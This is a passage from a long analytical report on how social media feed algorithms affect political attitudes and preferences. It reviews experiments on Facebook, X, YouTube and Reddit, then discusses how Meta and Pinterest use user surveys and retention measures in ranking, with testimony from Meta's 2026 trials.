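The rebuilt feed is a rough guide to what a platform could do, because it had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. Many users might welcome a polite tweet from the other political side if the pool contained one. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

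The audit measured what was in the feeds and how people felt just after reading each tweet. It couldn't measure lasting change, because nobody used the rebuilt feed for even a day. The participants had also been using Twitter for some time, so its algorithm may already have influenced their stated preferences and their choice of accounts to follow.

### Taking the algorithm away

The largest attempt to measure lasting effects was a series of experiments that Meta conducted with academics on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

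On Facebook, participants saw fewer posts with uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They saw more political posts on both platforms. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the ordinary feeds included quality terms that limited such posts.

Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization or other political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or took away political ads also left polarization unchanged. The chronological, reshare and like-minded papers were published on July 27, 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

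By 2020 Facebook's ordinary feed was built around meaningful social interactions (MSI), with some of the later corrections. The group given a chronological feed therefore went without MSI's ranking for three months, and their politics stayed much the same. This counts against the idea that the feed was continuously influencing people's attitudes and that those attitudes would drift back once the influence stopped.

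The experiment doesn't settle whether the feed had already changed participants' attitudes. They had used Facebook's algorithm for years before the experiment began, and any effect from those years might last through three months without the algorithm.

### Turning it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 Americans, which was possible because in 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. About a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed when they joined. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one.

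The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Viewed Ukraine's president positively | −7.4 | +0.8 |
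| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. The second group was about three times as large as the first, so the researchers would very likely have noticed if switching the algorithm off had reversed the effects of switching it on.

They traced the difference to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations, and it favored conservative posts. People who saw these posts began to follow some of the accounts that posted them. Even their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so they kept seeing much of the same material.

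This is the clearest evidence so far that a commercial feed can change what people think, and that removing the feed won't necessarily change them back. It could also plausibly explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, although nobody has run the same test there.

One weakness of the comparison is that the people who had the algorithm switched on had previously chosen to avoid it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and a feed that favored other kinds of posts might have influenced other people or no one.

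Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

The result is discouraging for a platform that switches from ranking by engagement to ranking by surveys, because its users will keep the accounts, channels and tastes they acquired under the old formula. An experiment on existing users could then find little difference between the two feeds, even if the feeds would affect new users very differently. That is a strong reason to run a decisive test on new users.

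### Five videos on the minimum wage

Evidence from YouTube suggests the opposite, though it covers a much shorter time. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Their four studies included 8,883 people.

In the first three studies, people saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got two from each side. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. The researchers asked about their policy views a week before and again right after.

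The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Moderates in one study stayed over seven minutes longer when a liberal opening video led to slanted recommendations. In another study, moderates who started with a conservative video left about five minutes sooner.

People's policy views barely changed. In most groups the effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The studies were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth study, people watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and making the series increasingly extreme had no more effect than keeping it at the same level of extremity.

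The researchers did find that moderates' views depended slightly on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. This makes the other results more convincing, because it shows that the survey could detect persuasion.

Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for this kind of research. The median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade was 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very short compared with normal YouTube use, since someone who watches for an hour a day sees almost 500 times as much in six months. The recommendations also weren't tailored to each person's history, and most Americans made up their minds about gun control long ago. Viewers might be easier to influence on a subject they had never thought about, such as fasting.

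The experiment is strong evidence that a few slanted recommendations do not radicalize the typical viewer. It provides little evidence about the viewer in the 60-video example, whose taste for outrage took 20 clips to develop.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Meta's chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of the effects may have canceled each other out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only participants' exposure to one kind of political post on X. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

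The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people, and the first three days had no changes. In one group, an extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In another, it added hostile posts that matched the person's own politics, and people saw 23% more. Chenyan Jia, a member of the team, explained in an article by Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts. Three quarters of the participants didn't notice any effect on their experience.

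The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States.

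Both estimates are imprecise. The true effect of seeing less hostility could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to about 4 degrees. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect.

Reducing hostility also lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4 in short surveys within the feed. By the end-of-study survey, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions. They didn't follow people after that, so nobody knows whether the warmth toward the other party wore off too. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España notes that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and warns against generalizing from the size of the effect.

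Time spent on X and the numbers of likes and reposts didn't change significantly, so X might have been able to make this change without losing much engagement. However, a study of this size could have missed a loss that a company would care about.

These results cast doubt on the hope that surveys would make feeds less divisive. The posts that made people colder toward the other side were attacks on that side, and such attacks remained just as common when Milli and colleagues rebuilt the feed from people's stated preferences. A platform could therefore rank posts by what users say they want and make them happier with their feeds, while still showing them the posts most likely to turn them against the other side.

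### Five feeds for six months

The longest of these experiments came out of a competition in which expert judges evaluated researchers' designs for feeds that might do some social good. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of these designs and two of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit. Their 9,386 participants used an extension that changed all three sites between September 2024 and February 2025, while a control group kept the ordinary feeds.

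Two of the feeds moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The third added news from 95 credible sources. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that went against party stereotypes, such as a liberal's post taking a typically conservative position. The fifth favored political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging".

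The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on people's hostility toward the other party relative to their own and on how they rated their recent experiences on the platforms.

| Feed | Partisan hostility | Experience of the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion and reasoning up, insults and outrage down | −0.042 | No significant decline |
| Added news | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Posts that defy stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 |
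| All five feeds together | −0.027 | −0.038 |

Overall, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as people warmed to the other side and cooled toward their own. They also became slightly more trusting of people in general, but the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

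The commercial effects were tiny and differed by platform. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its current feed already has the best possible balance between revenue and social good.

The news feed reduced hostility at least as much as any other feed, but people's experience of the platforms got worse. Nobody knows why, though the extra posts may have displaced ones that people valued, and news is often unpleasant. A company that kept whichever feed its users rated highest would have rejected this one. The feed that moved insults down had a similar effect on hostility without a significant loss in ratings, so reducing hostility doesn't always conflict with satisfying users. But a company could not have worked out from user ratings alone which feeds made people less hostile.

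None of the five feeds ranked posts by users' own survey answers. The one that used a language model to estimate what both parties would find valuable came closest, but its effect on hostility was not statistically significant, and people spent less time on X when they used it.

It is also hard to say whether these feeds changed people less than the ordinary ones did, because the control group kept the ordinary ones. If the ordinary feed had been making people more hostile, moving insults down may only have removed that influence. Adding news looks more like a new influence in a direction the researchers favored. Either would produce the same result on the feeling thermometer. The researchers discuss the ethics of designing algorithms to shift attitudes.

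### What a small average can hide

Stray and colleagues believe the effects leveled off within six months, since people tend to adjust to a new feed over about three months. If they are right, a platform that adopted such a feed could expect hostility to stay lower by about the amount they measured, but not to keep falling. However, the three-month estimate is based on how people use platforms, and their political views may take longer to settle.

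A feed could also have a large effect on a few people without changing the average much. If 2% of users, or 20 million people on a platform with a billion users, became 30 degrees colder toward the other party and everyone else stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.6 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues had a margin of error of about 2 degrees either way, so they couldn't have detected a change that small. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they say they can't rule out a small group of very susceptible viewers.

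People outside these trials posted as usual, as in Facebook's holdout tests, so the results don't include any effect on what friends and publishers write. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits, because people who are less hostile share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have an incentive to be more constructive. That seems likely for a feed that demotes insults. But if a feed is ranked by surveys and people say they want posts that agree with them, publishers might learn to write more of those.

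The trials also measured political attitudes, which aren't the same as preferences about what to watch or read. Liu and colleagues changed what people watched without changing their views on the minimum wage. Gauthier and colleagues changed people's views and the accounts they followed, but not how they felt about the other party. An effect on one therefore doesn't reliably predict an effect on the others. For example, researchers who asked only about Republicans and Democrats wouldn't detect that a feed had turned a football fan into someone who wants gambling videos every night.

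A trial that asked about wants would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two feeds, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. For a difference of 0.03, close to what Stray and colleagues found, they need about 17,400. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number, because researchers can then account for much of the initial variation between people. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 6,300 people in each group would be enough to detect the 0.03 difference.

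Academics would struggle to recruit that many people. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 3,739 answered the final survey. Liu and colleagues suspected that they had recruited almost as many people as they could for such a long task. Platforms don't have this difficulty, and Facebook could have asked the 100,000 people in its 2018 well-being survey what they wanted to see.

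## Survey questions chosen because they predict return visits, 2024 to 2026

Platforms survey far more people than any academic trial could recruit, but they choose which questions to use in ranking partly by checking whether the answers predict that people will come back.

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used item-level surveys. Some had found a survey that correlated with long-term retention, though there was no clear public evidence of this. Cunningham and colleagues add that the result depended on the question's wording and on how a firm defined retention, such as whether it counted views or sessions, and over what period.

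The more survey questions a platform tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to predict return visits by chance. If it tests 20 questions unrelated to retention, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even a real correlation may only mean that keen users give high ratings and also visit often. To find out whether ranking by a survey brings people back, a platform has to change the feed for some users and count their visits. Meta has since published two such experiments.

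### Videos that match people's interests

In January 2026 Meta described a survey for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta gets thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for differences in who gets the question and who answers it.

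Facebook had previously used simple rules to guess people's interests from their behavior. When the rules marked a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time (the rules' precision). A model trained on the survey raised precision to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that matched, up from 45.4%, and classified 71.5% of all videos correctly, up from 59.5%.

Together, these figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of the rated videos a match. The approximate breakdown per 1,000 rated videos is as follows.

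| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos marked as a match | 370 | 410 |
| Marked correctly | 180 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 135 |

Facebook's old rules were right slightly less often than if it had assumed that no video ever matched anyone's interests, which would have been correct 61% of the time. The survey model is clearly better, but by less than Social Media Today suggested when it reported a rise from 48.3% to more than 70%. The first figure is the old rules' precision, while the second is the new model's share of correct judgments.

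The survey model is small. Its inputs are predictions that Facebook's main ranking model already makes, such as whether a viewer will like or share a video, and some information about the viewer and the video. It learns which combinations go with a favorable answer. This makes efficient use of a few thousand answers a day, but it also means that the survey model relies heavily on predicted behavior, which the survey was supposed to improve on.

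Facebook uses these predictions at two stages. In the final ranking, it modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and lowers those with a low one. Earlier, it uses the predictions to help rebuild each viewer's interest profile and find more candidate videos that fit it. The earlier use may matter more, because the final ranking can only promote videos that are already candidates.

In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. People also got more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Meta says each use of the model improved its top retention measures, but its post gives no figures for them.

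Viewers evidently preferred the new feed, and Facebook lost no engagement by providing it. It is less certain that viewers got more value from it, because a video can match someone's interests without being good for them. A man who is trying to quit betting might still say that a video of betting tips matches his interests "a great deal".

A closer match may not mean that the feed changes people less. A feed can also induce preference change by keeping people's tastes the same when they would otherwise have changed. A girl who loves prank videos at 14 might have lost interest by 16 if Reels hadn't kept showing her better ones. Meta lists more diverse recommendations among the improvements it still has to make.

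### Asking people whether they will return

For *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely". They first chose the outcome they wanted to predict, return visits, and then designed a question around it. They drew on the theory of planned behavior in psychology, which holds that people's intentions strongly predict what they do.

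The survey appeared right after a video, even if the person had skipped it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Under the same conditions, they also asked the question about matching interests and "Was this video worth your time?"

The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day. They counted a return only if the person watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos, to exclude accidental app openings. The basic model used the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the day of the survey, the video's topic, and the person's age group. The researchers then measured how much adding a single survey answer improved the model's predictions.

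| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior and background | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Five percentage points is a large gain for one answer about one video, and the question's wording may explain some of it. Someone who opens the app every morning is very likely to return whatever they have just watched, so their answer may describe their habits more than the video.

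The basic model controls for habit using the 28 days of activity, but this works poorly for people with little history. In that group, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, share or comment did. The team had interviewed eight people about the wording beforehand, and seven could reliably tell the question apart from the other two. This suggests that people understand the question, but it doesn't show how much their answers depend on the video.

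### Boost, demote or leave alone

To use the survey in ranking, the team trained a model to predict the answer for any person and video:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input, such as the predicted chance of a like or the video's topic, and training sets the weights. The researchers left out people who chose "neither likely nor unlikely" because including them made the model worse at telling the others apart.

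The prediction p then adjusts the existing score:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

The researchers set the upper cutoff so that people would actually expect to return for about 80% of the boosted videos. For demotions, they aimed to be right 60% of the time. The example below applies the rule to three videos with invented scores, a boost of 0.05 and β set at 0.5.

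| Video | Old score | Predicted chance of "likely to return" | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Cooking clip | 1.03 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Travel diary | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

The order is now reversed. A travel diary at 0.95 would get the same boost as one at 0.77, but a prank at 0.05 would lose nearly twice as much as one at 0.20. The rule therefore separates bad videos from very bad ones better than it separates good videos from very good ones.

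Bakhshi and colleagues also report that the survey answers had little in common with any single engagement signal, which is a good reason to survey people. But the model used in place of the survey takes engagement predictions as some of its inputs, so the ranking misses anything in the answers that neither people's behavior nor the model's other inputs can predict.

### Three more visits in 10,000

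The team tested the rule in a live feed for 14 days. The results include the following changes.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skips | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper labels the column as percentage changes, but its note and text refer to the same figures as percentage points. Percentage changes make more sense, because sessions per user is a count and can't rise by a percentage point. Also, only a few percent of users touch controls of this kind at most platforms, so a fall of 2.6 points in "not interested" would have nearly eliminated its use.

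On that reading, the new ranking produced three more visits for every 10,000, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4 to 5.6. On a platform with five billion visits a day, three in 10,000 would be 1.5 million extra visits a day, so a company has good reason to want them. But the question, which was designed to bring people back, was far more effective at removing videos they disliked. Negative feedback fell about 50 times as much, in percentage terms, as visits rose.

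Meta's test provides some of the public evidence that was missing in 2024. It suggests that ranking by a survey can improve retention, but only very slightly.

Two weeks is a short time for judging retention. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, for example, looked good after a month but bad after two years. The 2025 preprint described the survey as capturing "longer term user intentions". In the version presented at the ICWSM conference in 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues are more careful and say that their results don't establish "longer-run user value effects", although the title still includes "Long-Term User Value".

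The published results also leave out the measure most useful for judging value. The researchers had a "worth your time" survey ready, but they don't report whether those ratings rose or fell while the new rule was live. Their results table lists only statistically significant changes, so a reader can't tell whether the test included that question.

### A prediction is not a cause

One Meta team found that survey answers about whether content matched users' interests did not significantly improve its predictions of who would return. But another team used the same question to rank videos and says that retention improved.

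Both can be right. A single answer about a single video may barely help predict whether someone will open the app tomorrow, especially when the model already takes into account how often they usually do. But slightly improving hundreds of recommendations could still give that person more reason to come back. A question can also predict visits well and be of little use in ranking. Asking people whether they have the app on their home screen would probably predict visits very well, but it wouldn't help choose between two videos.

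A platform that drops every question that fails to predict return visits might therefore drop some that would have increased those visits. The "worth your time" question did not improve the team's predictions, but at Facebook, ranking political posts by predicted answers to it had reduced views of misinformation. A test of next-day visits isn't designed to detect that benefit.

### What this way of choosing questions leaves out

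Surveys originally appealed to platforms because they could reveal preferences that behavior didn't. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years and helped write the workshop report, told Tech Policy Press that engagement shows what people want, while surveys come closer to what they "want to want". For example, people often say they would like posts that are more informative than the ones they click on.

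A question about returning is different because it asks for a forecast. Suppose the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example asks a guest, "How likely are you to go on eating these chips?" A guest who loves chips will say "very likely", and so will one who wishes somebody would take the bowl away. The host gets a good prediction of behavior but still doesn't know whether to refill the bowl.

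In ranking, the difference could look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Video | Say it was worth their time | Say they are likely to return for more |
|---|---|---|
| How to fix a dripping tap | 85% | 30% |
| Part 6 of a celebrity divorce | 45% | 80% |

If the model predicted these answers correctly, Meta's rule would boost the divorce video and demote the repair video. A "worth your time" term would do the opposite. Someone who has fixed the tap doesn't need another video about taps, so their answer counts against the video that helped them. If the company chooses between the two questions by how well they predict tomorrow's visits, it will keep the one that favors the divorce video, and it can still truthfully say that it ranks videos by what people tell it.

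Bakhshi and colleagues' data give some idea of how often this might happen. Overall, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time, and at 0.58 with answers about whether it matched the person's interests. (The preprint gave the same correlations with impossible margins of error, such as 0.71 to 0.75 for the 0.63, which the final version corrects to 0.61 to 0.65.) So videos that score well on the return question are mostly ones people consider worthwhile, but correlations of this size allow many exceptions.

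The exceptions are more likely for some subjects than others. For motivational, educational and do-it-yourself videos, people's answers about returning had a correlation of 0.69 with their answers about "worth your time", which suggests that people who value repair videos often expect to come back. For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was only 0.51, so one answer explains about a quarter of the variation in the other. In those subjects, answers about returning were more strongly correlated with whether the video matched people's interests.

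Neither question protects someone like the viewer in the 60-video example, whose tastes have already changed. The return question has the further weakness of favoring tastes that people need the app to satisfy. For example, it would favor a feed that interested someone in baking videos over one that interested them in baking, because they might leave the app to bake.

Bakhshi and colleagues suggest following people over time to see how their intentions change. Adding a comparison group on a barely personalized feed could help measure how much of that change personalization causes. They propose this research to learn how preferences shift and don't make it a condition for using the survey.

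### Pinterest's surveys and saved pins

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of things such as recipes and kitchen designs, surveys people to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The institute says the aim is to improve qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance" as well as engagement. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, Pinterest uses surveys in the launch test, whereas Facebook puts survey predictions into its ranking formula.

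Survey answers are a more independent check on a model if Pinterest didn't train it to score well on the survey. A formula that maximizes a predicted answer tends to select videos for which the prediction is too high, just as a company that hires whoever interviews best will end up with some people who are only good at interviews. The survey can still lose its independence if engineers try enough models and launch whichever scores best.

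Pinterest also works on return visits more directly. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a system for Pinterest's search-based recommendations that links each save to return visits to the saved item, which may come days or weeks later. The ranking can then favor items that people are likely to save and come back to.

Returning to a saved picture seems a better sign of value than watching more videos the next day. Someone who saves a picture of a kitchen in March and opens it again in April, when the builder arrives, has gone back to it for a purpose. The workshop's participants had similarly reported that deliberate actions such as bookmarking tended to be more valuable for retention than casual ones. But returning is still behavior, and people also go back to pictures that make them unhappy, such as those of a body they would like to have.

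Pinterest also cites retention in its public case for surveys and quality scores. The company worked with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute on a field guide to non-engagement signals for other platforms. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the guide's practical uses include tuning for emotional well-being and improving user retention. The retention argument is sensible because other companies are more likely to adopt surveys that pay for themselves, but it gives them no reason to adopt surveys that cost more than they bring in.

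### Does value bring people back?

The firms reply that value and return visits go together, so a survey that predicts return visits will usually capture value too. Bakhshi and colleagues write of a "natural alignment" between a better experience for users and the platform's growth. Their own test gives this limited support, since complaints fell while visits rose. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also offers some support, because in it the deliberate "system 2" decides whether to visit.

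But people no longer need some valuable services once those services have worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute praises the dating app Hinge for its "We Met" feature, which asks people how their in-person dates went. A wonderful first date is the best outcome Hinge can offer, but afterward that person may have no reason to open the app again. If Hinge kept only the questions whose favorable answers predicted more visits, it could easily drop this one.

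Mark Zuckerberg testified at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 that Meta used to have goals for increasing the time people spent on Instagram, but had deliberately moved to "utility", on the "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said that using social media from an early age had addicted her and worsened her depression. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, had confronted Zuckerberg with his earlier statement to Congress that Instagram's staff had no such goals. *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Education Week, says that Lanier produced internal documents that seemed to contradict that statement.

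He dated the change in a deposition that jurors in a separate New Mexico case watched in March. He said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", but that from sometime in 2017 the company focused on other metrics (Lee (2026), in *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). That fits the history of Facebook's feed, since the company began developing meaningful social interactions that year.

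It fits less well with some of the documents shown at the Los Angeles trial. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, jurors saw internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximize scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. A milestone may be a forecast rather than a target, but a company that expects 46 minutes will notice if it gets 42, even if no engineer has a goal for time spent and no ranking formula includes it.

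Even if valuable things get more use, as Zuckerberg assumed, it doesn't follow that things that get more use are valuable. A company needs the second claim to treat time or visits as a proxy for value. Lanier raised this problem by asking whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. The Associated Press quotes Zuckerberg as answering, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and adding that he didn't think it applied. In Bansal's account (2026), *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, he accepted that it can be true but not in this case.

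Kelly Stonelake, who worked with Meta for nearly 15 years, told Bansal that the company often framed its growth goals internally as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent". She is suing Meta over alleged discrimination and retaliation, so she isn't a neutral witness. If she is right, Meta used opens per day, which measures return visits, alongside time spent rather than as a more benign replacement for it.

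Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement. The plaintiff had to prove that the company had intentionally addicted its users, in a sense the law recognizes, and that this had harmed her.

Survey questions chosen to predict return visits couldn't have helped the jury with that. Someone who opens Instagram 20 times a day to talk to friends and someone who does so because they can't stop are both very likely to come back. Answers to "Do you wish you used Instagram less?" would probably distinguish the two, but they might predict who returns the next day no better than answers to "worth your time" do.
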